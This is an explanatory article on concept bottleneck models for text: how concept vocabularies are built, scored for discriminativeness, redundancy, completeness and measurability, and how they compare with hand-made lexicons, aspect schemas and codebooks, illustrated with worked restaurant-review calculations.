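# How concept vocabularies for text models are generated and selected

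## What is a concept vocabulary, and what does it do in a text model?

A concept vocabulary is a list of properties, each stated in ordinary words, that some text classifiers use to describe a document before predicting anything about it. For restaurant reviews, the list might include "praises the food", "mentions slow service" and "reports food poisoning". The classifier gives a review a value for each property, then predicts the label (say, whether the reviewer would go back) from those values alone. Researchers call this kind of classifier a concept bottleneck model because the text can affect the prediction only through these values.

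An ordinary neural network for the same task turns the review into several hundred unnamed numbers and computes the label from them. It may well be accurate, but nobody can tell from any one of those numbers why the review was labeled negative. In a concept bottleneck model, each number corresponds to a named concept, so a reader can check the number against the text and dispute it if it looks wrong.

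*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and applied it to images. The concepts came from experts: ten graded signs of joint damage, such as bone spurs, for knee x-rays, and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of birds. The paper cites earlier systems, from 2009, that recognised faces and animals through named attributes but lost ground once neural networks could predict labels directly from pixels with fewer mistakes. Its own results suggested that predicting through concepts need not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 in the severity grade, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it got the species wrong 19.9 percent of the time, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

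The obstacle on text was labour, because people had to write the list of concepts and fill in a value for each one on every training example. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, point out that a person may have to read a whole document to decide the value of one concept. They gave part of both jobs to ChatGPT. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, gave both jobs entirely to GPT-4 in their Text Bottleneck Model. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many methods for text now rely on an explicit inventory of concepts or on a set that a language model proposed.

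### From text to values to label

In such a model, a concept is a property of a text that a person can state in words and that can take a value. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, represent each concept c with a function φ_c that takes a text and returns a number. In one of their examples, the function returns 1 if a doctor's note describes an elderly patient and 0 if it doesn't. This number is the concept value, and the person or language model that assigns it is the annotator.

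The vocabulary is the full list of concepts that the model may use. Feng and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers fix a larger pool of candidate concepts in advance, collect values for all of them, and keep a small subset. The size of that subset varies widely. Feng and colleagues often keep about five concepts, Ludan and colleagues keep at most thirty, and Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use between 208 and 476, depending on the dataset.

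Last comes the predictor, a simple model that turns the concept values into a label. Koh and colleagues write the whole arrangement as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to its concept values and f maps those values to the prediction. For a yes-or-no label the predictor is usually a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(θ₀ + Σₖ θₖ φₖ(x))

Here φₖ(x) is the value of the k-th concept for the text x, θₖ is the weight of that concept, and θ₀ is the constant that remains when every concept value is zero. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples.

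Suppose a restaurant review reads, "Superb pasta, though it took an hour to get there," and the label is whether the reviewer would go back. Training has produced a constant of 0.5 and the weights below (the numbers are invented), and the annotator has interpreted the hour as a wait for the food.

| Concept | Weight | Value for this review | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| praises the food | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
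| mentions slow service | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| reports food poisoning | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.2, and sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55, so the model predicts about a 55 percent chance that the reviewer returns.

The same arithmetic works for other kinds of labels. To predict a star rating, the predictor leaves out the sigmoid and outputs the sum. To choose among several topics, it keeps a separate set of weights for each topic and picks the topic with the highest total.

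### Explaining the model and explaining one prediction

The weight column is a global explanation, meaning it describes the model's behaviour over all reviews. In the example, food poisoning matters most globally. A local explanation describes the prediction for one review. Food poisoning plays no part in the prediction for the example review because its value is 0, while good food and slow service moved the prediction in opposite directions.

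Sun and colleagues build their local explanations from the last column by multiplying each value by its weight and showing the concepts with the largest products. Ludan and colleagues also require their annotator to copy out the passage that supports each value. In their restaurant example, "Customer Recommendation" and "Food Quality" have the largest weights overall, and "Menu Variety" has a small one. For one review, the annotator scored the recommendation and the menu positively and the atmosphere and value for money negatively. The weighted sum came to three stars, and a reader who disagrees with that rating can identify the specific line they dispute.

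A reader can also correct a concept's value. Suppose the annotator misread the pasta review, and the hour it mentions was the drive to the restaurant. Setting "mentions slow service" to 0 raises the sum to 1.7 and the probability to about 85 percent. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention and caution that it shows only how the model's output depends on the value. The higher probability is therefore not evidence that faster service would bring the guest back. Similarly, a model of arthritis may rely on swelling because swelling tends to accompany the disease, even if it doesn't cause it.

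### Yes, no, and 0.2

The values in the example are binary, but many systems use categories. Ludan and colleagues map "positive" to +1, "negative" to −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" to 0. These scores are easy to read but lose some information. For example, a product review that mentions both good and bad workmanship is "uncertain" on their sample concept "build quality", so it gets the same 0 as a review that doesn't mention workmanship. Koh and colleagues' x-ray concepts are ordinal, meaning their values are grades in a fixed order.

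Continuous values can fall anywhere on a scale. Sun and colleagues obtain them with a sentence embedding model, a network that represents a piece of text as a list of numbers (a text embedding). They embed the concept and the document, then take the dot product of the two lists, which is larger when the texts are more alike. This takes less computation than asking a language model about every concept in every text. Asking about 476 concepts for each of the 560,000 texts in DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, would take about 267 million queries, while the embedding method needed about 1.6 hours.

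The meaning of a continuous value is less clear. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird without a grey breast. A person asked whether the breast is grey enters 0. A continuous score may be 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, and the predictor can use that 0.2 as a clue to the species, even though neither feature is part of the concept's name.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested an extreme case of this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always 0, so a predictor given those values should have been right half the time. Given the concept network's continuous scores instead, it was right 69 percent of the time. They had trained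 the concept network first, without any odd-or-even labels, so nothing in its training had pushed it to encode the answer. The scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and different digits lie at different distances.

The usual name for this is information leakage. (A leaky concept is a different fault: its wording restates the label, so that even a plain yes or no gives the answer away.) Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a way to measure it, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write for each concept k as

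leakage = max(0, [I(ĉₖ; y) − I(cₖ; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The true value of the concept is cₖ and the model's value is ĉₖ. The score is above zero when knowing the model's value reduces uncertainty about the label more than knowing the true value does.

Moreau and colleagues show leakage in news articles with pictures. Early in training, the values for "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as they should be. But the values for food, music and technology articles also formed three separate clumps, and there is no reason why a food article should be more athletic than a music article. On the text-only news dataset AG News, a model with continuous values scored 0.212 on leakage and classified 91.0 percent of articles correctly. When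 they trained the concept layer and the predictor separately, leakage fell to 0.028 and accuracy to 86.6 percent. Some of the accuracy of models with continuous values may therefore come from information that is missing from the explanation. However, their own model, which used a training penalty on leakage and a more flexible predictor, reduced leakage to 0.005 with little loss of accuracy, at 90.6 percent.

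*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a blunter test for leakage, on images. It shuffles the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the picture or its class, then retrains each model and checks how much accuracy remains. By the paper's measures, a bottleneck model with continuous values leaked strongly.

The label enters Sun and colleagues' training scores more directly. ChatGPT wrote the concepts for each class separately, and a correction step sets a score to 0 whenever the concept and the text belong to different classes. If "praises the food" came from the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the food gets a 0 on it. The step raised accuracy on AG News from 90.1 to 94.5 percent, but the concept layer now learns from scores that partly reflect the text's class as well as its content.

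Binary values prevent most of this leakage because a 0 or 1 can't carry extra hints. Parisini and colleagues say that no leakage is possible when the concept network is trained separately from the task and passes on only 0s and 1s. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, drawn at random, can together capture a surprising amount about the data.

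### Two reviews with the same values

Ludan and colleagues describe a vocabulary with only two concepts, "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality", applied to two restaurant reviews. The three-star reviewer praises the food and ambience but finds the menu limited. The five-star reviewer finds everything excellent, including the choice of dishes. Both reviews get +1 on both concepts, even though their star ratings differ.

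No choice of weights can give the two reviews different predicted ratings, because the prediction is θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ for both. If these were the only two reviews, the prediction that minimizes squared error would be four stars for each, which is one star too high for one review and one too low for the other. The local explanations are also identical. Both list good food and good atmosphere, so they don't explain why one guest was less happy than the other. A person immediately sees the difference in the texts, but the model's vocabulary has no concept for it.

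If "Menu Variety" is added to the vocabulary, the first review scores −1 on it and the second scores +1. With a weight of 1 on this concept and the rest of the sum still at 4, the model now gives the first review three stars and the second five, and the explanation includes the menu.

Two concepts with three possible values each can sort reviews into at most nine groups, and thirty such concepts can sort them into up to about 200 trillion. But even thirty concepts will put these two reviews in the same group unless at least one concerns the menu or something that varies with it.

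Continuous values might let the model distinguish them without the missing concept, which is how leakage does harm. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial task with three independent yes-or-no properties, in which the label is positive when at least two hold. They then left one property out of the vocabulary. With the true yes-or-no values of the other two, a predictor reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). With continuous values for the same two concepts, and with both parts of the model trained together, it reached 0.999, because the two scores also carried information about the missing property. In the restaurant case, the short menu might lower the score for "Atmosphere", and the explanation would then wrongly give atmosphere as the reason.

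Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are too strict about leakage, because real vocabularies are almost never complete. A model that uses only the named concepts will often be too inaccurate to use, and it can't fully explain its predictions when an important concept is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore considers some leakage benign, provided that the model still improves when a person corrects its concept values. This position is reasonable for someone who mainly wants good predictions and corrections that work. It is less comfortable for someone who reads the explanations, because a wrong reason is harder to notice than a missing one.

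The direct remedy is to add the missing concept to the list, but a person or program must first think of it. If "Menu Variety" is absent from the candidate pool, no selection method can pick it. Feng and colleagues doubt that a pool fixed in advance can ever be safe from such omissions, because even "smoking status", in a model that predicts hospital readmission, has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit and whether the patient uses other substances.

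## What makes one set of concepts better than another?

The concept "Menu Variety" separated two reviews that the restaurant model had treated alike, but not every candidate concept is as useful. Ludan and colleagues rated the concepts GPT-4 proposed for six datasets. On average, they judged 25 percent redundant, 15 percent leaky (meaning the concept gave away the answer), 9 percent harder to measure than the label, 6 percent subjective and 1 percent irrelevant.

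Eight invented restaurant reviews can show how researchers compute most of these qualities. Reviews 1 to 4 are positive and reviews 5 to 8 are negative.

| Concept | Holds for reviews | Separation score | Mutual information (bits) | Correct predictions from this concept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praises the food | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 7 of 8 |
| calls the food tasty | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 7 of 8 |
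| mentions friendly staff | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 6 of 8 |
| mentions the price | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| reviewer was satisfied | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

### Telling the labels apart

Discriminativeness is how well a concept separates texts with different labels. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, measure it with the separation score:

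S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

Z is 1 if the concept holds for a text and 0 if it doesn't, Y is the label (here 1 for positive and 0 for negative), and E is the average. All three reviews that praise the food are positive, so the first average is 1. Of the other five, only review 4 is positive, so the second average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. "Mentions the price" holds for two positive and two negative reviews, so both averages are 0.5 and the score is 0.

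The separation score takes no account of how often a concept occurs. Suppose that half of a thousand reviews are negative and that exactly one, a negative one, reports food poisoning. The score for "reports food poisoning" is then 0.5, although the concept helps with a single review. Mutual information, the quantity behind the leakage score, corrects for this:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

The label uncertainty H(Y) is one bit when half the reviews are positive, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the concept's value is known. For food poisoning, the difference between the two is about 0.001 bits. For "praises the food" it is 0.55 bits, because no uncertainty remains about the three reviews that praise the food and 0.72 bits remain about each of the other five. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a filter with a similar purpose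 that drops both concepts that texts rarely express and concepts that fit every class equally.

Both formulas require labelled texts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a score that needs no labels, based on how concentrated the concept values are. The test mixed real attributes of birds with random words, three to one, then removed concepts one by one to improve the score. Random words made up 17.9 percent of the removals, a small gain over the 13.7 percent when concepts were removed at random. More than four in five of the concepts removed using the score were real attributes.

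### Two concepts that do one job

This example leaves out "reviewer was satisfied" for now, since it only restates the label. The two best remaining concepts by either formula are "praises the food" and "calls the food tasty". Together they classify seven of the eight reviews correctly, the same number as either one alone, because both miss review 4. If the lower-scoring "mentions friendly staff" replaces one of them, the rule that a review is positive if it praises the food or mentions friendly staff classifies all eight correctly.

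The usual check for redundancy is the correlation between two concepts' values. It is 1 for "praises the food" and "calls the food tasty", and about 0.15 for either of these and "mentions friendly staff". A more direct check measures how much a new concept reveals about the label once the values of the others are known. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) compares the predicted label probabilities with and without the new concept, using a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Averaged over texts, that distance is the conditional mutual information I(Z; Y | C), where Z is the new concept, Y is the label and C is the set of concepts already chosen. If C contains only "praises the food", then "calls the food tasty" adds nothing, while "mentions friendly staff" adds 0.45 bits, more than the 0.31 bits it provides alone.

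Developers can also compare the meanings of the concepts' names. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) does this with text embeddings, which group "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" as "supernatural entities". A later step groups concepts that occur in the same texts. The two methods can give different results. "Mentions fast service" and "mentions slow service" have similar names but rarely hold for the same review, whereas "mentions the wine list" and "mentions white tablecloths" mean different things but may well hold for the same restaurants. Dropping the tablecloth concept would barely reduce the predictor's accuracy, but the model's explanations could then never include it.

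When Bhan and colleagues left out the grouping by shared texts, their models for three datasets needed 19, 26 and 24 concepts instead of 12, 18 and 14. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, so the main drawback of the duplicates was a longer list to read.

### How much the whole set captures

Coverage belongs to the set, so no score for a single concept can measure it. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, state the ideal as y ⊥ x | c: once the concept values c are known, the text x provides no further information about the label y. Real vocabularies fall short of this, and Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure by how much:

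completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The first accuracy is the highest that any predictor can reach from the concept values. In the example, chance accuracy is 0.5. If the full model gets every review right, completeness is (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 for "praises the food", 0.5 for "mentions friendly staff", and 1 for the pair.

For one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, there is no need to train anything. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the best accuracy is

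½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| · Pr(c)

where the sum runs over the concept's two values and h is the full model's prediction, coded as +1 or −1. For "praises the food" this is ½ + ½ (1 × 3/8 + 0.6 × 5/8) = 0.875, or seven reviews in eight.

The shortcut fails for sets of several concepts, because concepts that are useless alone can determine the label together. Suppose that half of all reviews use words of praise, that half are sarcastic regardless of wording, and that sarcasm always reverses the meaning. Each concept has a separation score of 0 for the label, but together they predict it perfectly. Yeh and colleagues give the general case, where the label depends on whether an odd number of m concepts hold. Completeness is 0 for any m − 1 of these concepts and 1 for all m.

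Completeness also depends on the predictor. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network, which can learn the rule about sarcasm that a weighted sum of the two concepts cannot express. Completeness measured with a network may therefore overstate how well the same concepts would work in a linear concept bottleneck model.

One way to divide the credit among the concepts is to remove each in turn and see how much accuracy falls. Duplicates defeat this method. In a vocabulary with both food concepts and friendly staff, removing either food concept costs nothing, though removing both reduces the score from eight reviews to six. Yeh and colleagues instead average the gain from adding a concept over every order in which the set could be built up. Their score for concept i, called ConceptSHAP, is

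sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where η is completeness, m is the number of concepts, and S runs over all sets that leave out concept i. With two concepts, food gets 0.625 and staff 0.375. Once "calls the food tasty" joins them, each of the three gets 0.333. The credits still add up to 1, but "praises the food" now looks no more important than friendly staff, because it shares its credit with a duplicate.

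Yeh and colleagues tried this on film reviews, where four concepts recovered 0.97 of a neural network's advantage over chance. One concept matched blunt phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another matched milder negative phrases. The milder concept got more credit, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect this is because it catches weakly negative reviews that the blunt one misses, much as "friendly staff" catches review 4.

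### Complete compared with what?

A set of concepts can be complete with respect to a model and still miss much of the information in the texts about the label. *AnyBottle* (2026) used 30 concepts to classify AG News articles with 70.5 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 69.7 percent of the language-model classifier they were meant to explain. The completeness formula therefore counts the set as complete. But a linear classifier with a full dictionary of 9,710 features (patterns found inside a neural network) reached 88.3 percent on the same task. The 30 concepts may explain the language-model classifier well, but they leave out much of the information that distinguishes topics such as sports and business.

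Bhan and colleagues instead train their concept model with an extra, unnamed channel that runs from the text embedding straight to the label. They stop adding concepts once the model without the channel scores 95 percent as high as the model with it. On a dataset of medical abstracts, the procedure stopped at 15 concepts and 56.7 percent accuracy, compared with 62.7 percent for the original BERT classifier. A concept model can therefore meet this standard and still be less accurate than the model it replaces.

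*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for concepts discovered inside a trained network, the error in rebuilding the network's internal numbers from those concepts puts an upper limit on incompleteness. A small error therefore ensures good coverage, but coverage may still be good when the error is large, since the lost details may have nothing to do with the label.

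### Size, and a theorem about it

Coverage is easy with an unlimited list of concepts, but nobody can read 30,000 of them, and most are often unnecessary. On AG News, *AnyBottle* reports 90.4 percent accuracy both for a classifier with 31,477 features and for one with about 94 concepts. On five datasets, Bhan and colleagues used 12 to 19 concepts where two earlier methods used 41 to 78, and their accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower.

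The total number of concepts can hide how many the model relies on. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for image models, ranks the concepts by how much each supports the correct class. It then hides all the concepts, restores them in that order, and plots the accuracy. An early rise means that a few concepts provide most of the evidence. The evidence is more spread out across the 94 concepts for AG News, where the model needs about 63 of them to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy.

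Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that a small set can also predict better. Their theorem compares a concept model with a baseline that predicts from the whole embedding. It rests on strong assumptions:

- Each input is an embedding of d numbers, and the inputs spread equally in all directions.
- The label is an exact weighted sum of those numbers, without noise. The true weights are ω\*.
- Each concept is a direction in the embedding space.
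- Both models are linear, are fitted by least squares to n examples, and are judged by squared error.

The expected loss R of the concept model is then

R(concepts) = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R(baseline) + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε

Here |C| is the number of concepts, and the misspecification ε = ‖ω\*C⊥‖² is the squared length of the part of the true weights that the concepts cannot express. If the label depends on food and staff but the vocabulary covers only food, ε is the squared length of the staff part.

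If the concepts capture everything relevant, ε is 0 and only the first term remains. The bracket is then less than 1 and shrinks as |C| gets smaller, so the shortest sufficient list has the lowest loss. An irrelevant concept increases |C| without reducing ε and makes the model worse. If the concepts miss something relevant, the second term matters more as n grows. A short, slightly incomplete list may have a lower loss when there are few labelled examples, but with many examples the missing concepts raise the loss more than extra concepts would.

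The exact formula is less trustworthy than the trend it shows. The proof replaces (CX)†, the pseudoinverse of a product, with X†C†, which is not equal to it in general. As a result, the formula describes a model that learns weights on the whole embedding and then discards whatever lies outside the concepts, whereas an ordinary concept bottleneck model learns its weights from the concept values. For example, suppose d = 2, there is one training example, and the only concept points in exactly the same direction as the true weights, which have length 1. The formula gives a loss of 0.375, but a regression on that concept's values has a loss of 0 because it recovers the weight from the one example.

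Despite this error, there is still a good argument for short lists. If the label is an exact weighted sum of five concept values, five sufficiently different examples determine the weights, whereas an embedding of 1,000 numbers generally needs 1,000 examples. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also found, as expected, that shorter lists did better with few training images and longer lists with many on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They didn't test this on text.

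### Can anyone fill in the values?

A concept is measurable if different annotators, human or machine, give it the same value for the same text. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's values with those of crowd workers. The median correlation across concepts was 0.814 for restaurant reviews and 0.317 for fake news. The fake news figure was lower partly because of concepts such as "Fact Checking", for which GPT-4 had no outside source to consult but still labeled a text as fact-checkable.

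For agreement among several people, a common measure is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 among four people who judged whether short texts expressed ambition or envy. A language model matched the majority judgment 92 percent of the time. That test excluded texts with a fragile human majority, so the model would probably do worse on borderline cases.

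Poor measurement also distorts the explanation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that random errors in a concept's values shrink its weight towards zero, in the simplest case multiplying it by V / (V + U), where V is the variance of the true values and U is the variance of the errors. Equal variances halve the weight. The errors also shift the weights of correlated concepts, even if those concepts' own values are perfect. A vague concept may therefore look unimportant only because the annotator often got its values wrong.

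A related problem arises when a developer finds an unnamed feature in a network and names it afterwards. The name may fit different texts from those that activate the feature. If Z records whether the feature is active and Ẑ whether the text fits the name, Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of texts fitting a feature's name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the name. If a feature is active on reviews 1, 2 and 3 but its name, "praises the pasta", fits only 1 and 2, precision is 1 and recall is two thirds. The separation score can then change by at most 0.53. It falls by only 0.13, from 0.80 to 0.67, so the limit is loose in this example, but it becomes tight as the name improves.

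Perfect agreement doesn't correct a wrong definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, show with simulations that a more accurate language model doesn't remove the bias that a badly defined concept introduces. If a developer wants to know about waiting times but defines the concept as "complains about the staff", a better annotator will only measure complaints about the staff more reliably.

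### Concepts that score too well

"Reviewer was satisfied" has the best score in every column of the table, and on its own it would make a vocabulary that is complete, free of duplicates and easy to measure. But it doesn't explain why the model called a review such as review 4 positive, because "positive" already means that the reviewer was satisfied.

The leakage formula of Parisini and colleagues doesn't detect when a concept's true value already gives the label away, because the true value and the model's value both carry one bit about the label, so the leakage is 0. Neither does a test in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The test starts with the concepts least correlated with the label and trains one classifier on their true values and another on the model's values. Leakage is present if the second classifier does better. This would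 detect a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

Someone therefore has to judge from the wording whether a concept gives a reason for the label or restates it, and the difference isn't always clear. When Ludan and colleagues' program added "Customer Recommendation" to its vocabulary for Yelp reviews, the error in the predicted star rating dropped sharply, but adding "Mention of Overpricing" hardly changed it. A recommendation arguably just restates a high rating, while overpricing is a reason for a low one. A program that keeps whatever improves prediction will favour "Customer Recommendation".

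Broad concepts create a milder version of the same conflict. "Praises something about the visit" holds for reviews 1 to 4 and can replace both the food and staff concepts. This makes the set smaller without reducing coverage, but the reader can no longer see that review 4 was positive because of the staff. The four film-review concepts of Yeh and colleagues have the same weakness. They recover almost all of the network's accuracy, but two of them amount to little more than "uses negative phrases".

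Different sets of concepts can also score equally well. Pairing "calls the food tasty" with friendly staff classifies the eight reviews as well as pairing "praises the food" with friendly staff. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes an artificial dataset with 15 possible concepts, seven combinations of which classify the data accurately. Accuracy is no basis for choosing among the seven, although each would explain the same predictions in different terms.

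## What do hand-made concept lists offer?

When several sets of concepts predict equally well, a researcher can still prefer one because it fits an existing theory or because earlier studies used it. Hand-written lists can have both advantages. Social scientists made such lists long before concept bottleneck models existed. Some are lexicons, which give the words that signal each concept. Others are aspect schemas, which name the things an opinion can be about, or codebooks, which define each concept and add rules for doubtful cases.

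### Counting words

Philip Stone and colleagues at Harvard built an early computerised lexicon, the General Inquirer, in the 1960s. A better-known successor is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues. Lexicon makers build a category such as "positive emotion" by collecting candidate words from dictionaries and thesauruses and having judges vote on which ones belong. They validate it by checking whether the word counts agree with an independent measure, such as people's ratings of the same texts.

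The score is usually the share of a text's words that are on the list:

score = 100 × (matching words / all words)

Hand-made categories tend to be small. *Empath* (2016) describes LIWC as having only 40 topical and emotional categories, many with fewer than 100 words. Empath's own lexicon has 200 categories, including "neglect" (with words such as "deprive") and "technology" (with "ipad"). The category names came from existing knowledge bases and research on emotion, a program found related words in 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction, and people checked the results. Categories learned from a far larger collection, 100 billion words of news, agreed less well with LIWC, at 0.84, than those learned from fiction.

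Counting words doesn't capture how they fit together. "The food was very good" and "The food was not good" each have one positive word in five, so both score 20 on a list of positive words. A programmer can add a rule that reverses any positive word within three words of "not" or "can't". The rule corrects this example but misses "I can't say the food was good", and it wrongly reverses "not only good but cheap". A word's meaning can also change with context, as "pretty" is a compliment in "a pretty room" but not in "pretty bad". The pasta review from the first section says that the food "took an hour to get there", which scores 0 on a list containing "slow", "late" and "wait".

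Anyone who counts the words from the same list in the same text gets the same score, and a reader can find every word that contributed to it.

### Four aspects of a restaurant

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, an annotator records the opinion a text expresses about each item on a fixed list. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used four aspects of a restaurant: food, service, ambiance and noise. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowd workers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. For instance, a worker might change excellent lobster to terrible lobster, or remove any mention of the lobster. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text on each aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five rated it overall from one to five stars.

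A label counted as the majority label if at least three of the five workers chose it. For 99 percent of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor had been asked to make, and 88 percent of the texts had a majority star rating. If five people chose among three labels at random, at least three would agree on some label for 63 percent of texts, but on the label the editor intended for only 21 percent. The 99 percent is therefore strong evidence that the workers understood the aspects.

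The labels are less reliable when a review doesn't fit the options. For "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three workers marked the food as negative, one as positive and one as "can't tell". The scheme has no option for mediocre food, so the dataset records the opinion of the food as negative.

Fixed aspects and deliberate edits also let researchers measure how much each concept matters. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the workers' rating by an average of 1.84 stars, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, to predict the stars and gave it the edited pairs. Its predictions rose by 1.90 stars for food, close to the workers' 1.84, but by 1.42 for service, well above their 0.98. The model therefore appears to weight service more heavily than people do. Researchers could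 not have learned this from the original reviews alone, because good food and good service often occur together in them.

### A small kappa calculation

Raw agreement can be misleading for concepts that rarely occur. Suppose two people check 100 reviews for "mentions slow service". Both say yes to 15 and no to 75, and each says yes alone to another 5. They agree on 90 percent of the reviews. Each says yes 20 percent of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa, the version of the statistic for two annotators, is then

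κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Now suppose they check the same reviews for "reports food poisoning". Both say yes to 1 review and no to 95, and each says yes to 2 that the other rejects. Raw agreement rises to 96 percent, but chance agreement is 94.2 percent, so kappa is only 0.31. They agree on only one of the five reviews that either of them flags, and most of their agreement comes from reviews that obviously have nothing to do with food poisoning.

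### Rules for doubtful cases

A codebook is meant to raise agreement by settling such cases in advance. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) puts three political-science codebooks into a common format. Each category has a name, a short definition and, where possible, notes on what it includes and excludes, with examples of both. In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that becomes violent. Neither group may be a state force, so a fight between students and police counts as a "violent political demonstration". Even detailed rules can conflict. One example in the same codebook classifies an attack on two brothers over a land dispute as a riot, although the quoted report mentions no crowd or sizeable group.

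Coders use the Manifesto Project's codebook to assign each sentence of a party's election programme to a policy category. Halterman and Keith's version has 142 categories. The one for support of the welfare state explicitly excludes education, so a call for more school funding belongs in another category. If a concept bottleneck model used the welfare category as a concept, a reader who saw only its name might well misunderstand the model's explanation.

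The same name can also be defined differently in different projects. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. Two studies that both report "protests" may therefore count different events, and readers can find the difference in the codebooks.

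A written codebook may leave out some of the rules its coders use. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for deciding whether statements about European summits claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe the outcome. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Independent coders who used the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original team had developed conventions that a reader can't fully recover from the codebook.

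For a concept as broad as hate speech, a single definition may be hard to apply consistently. Kennedy and colleagues instead ask several narrower questions, such as whether a comment insults its target or calls for violence, and combine the answers into one scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) names the statistical method. For a yes-or-no question, a model of this kind has the form

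p(yes) = sigmoid(θ − δ − ρ)

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how severe the question is, and ρ is how reluctant the annotator is to say yes. (Graded answers need an extra term for each step.) Suppose a comment has θ = 1, the question about insults has δ = −1 and the question about violence has δ = 3. An average annotator, with ρ = 0, says yes to the insult question with probability 0.88 and to the violence question with probability 0.12. For an annotator with ρ = 1, the first probability falls to 0.73. The model can thus separate a mild comment from a lenient annotator, which a majority vote can't do.

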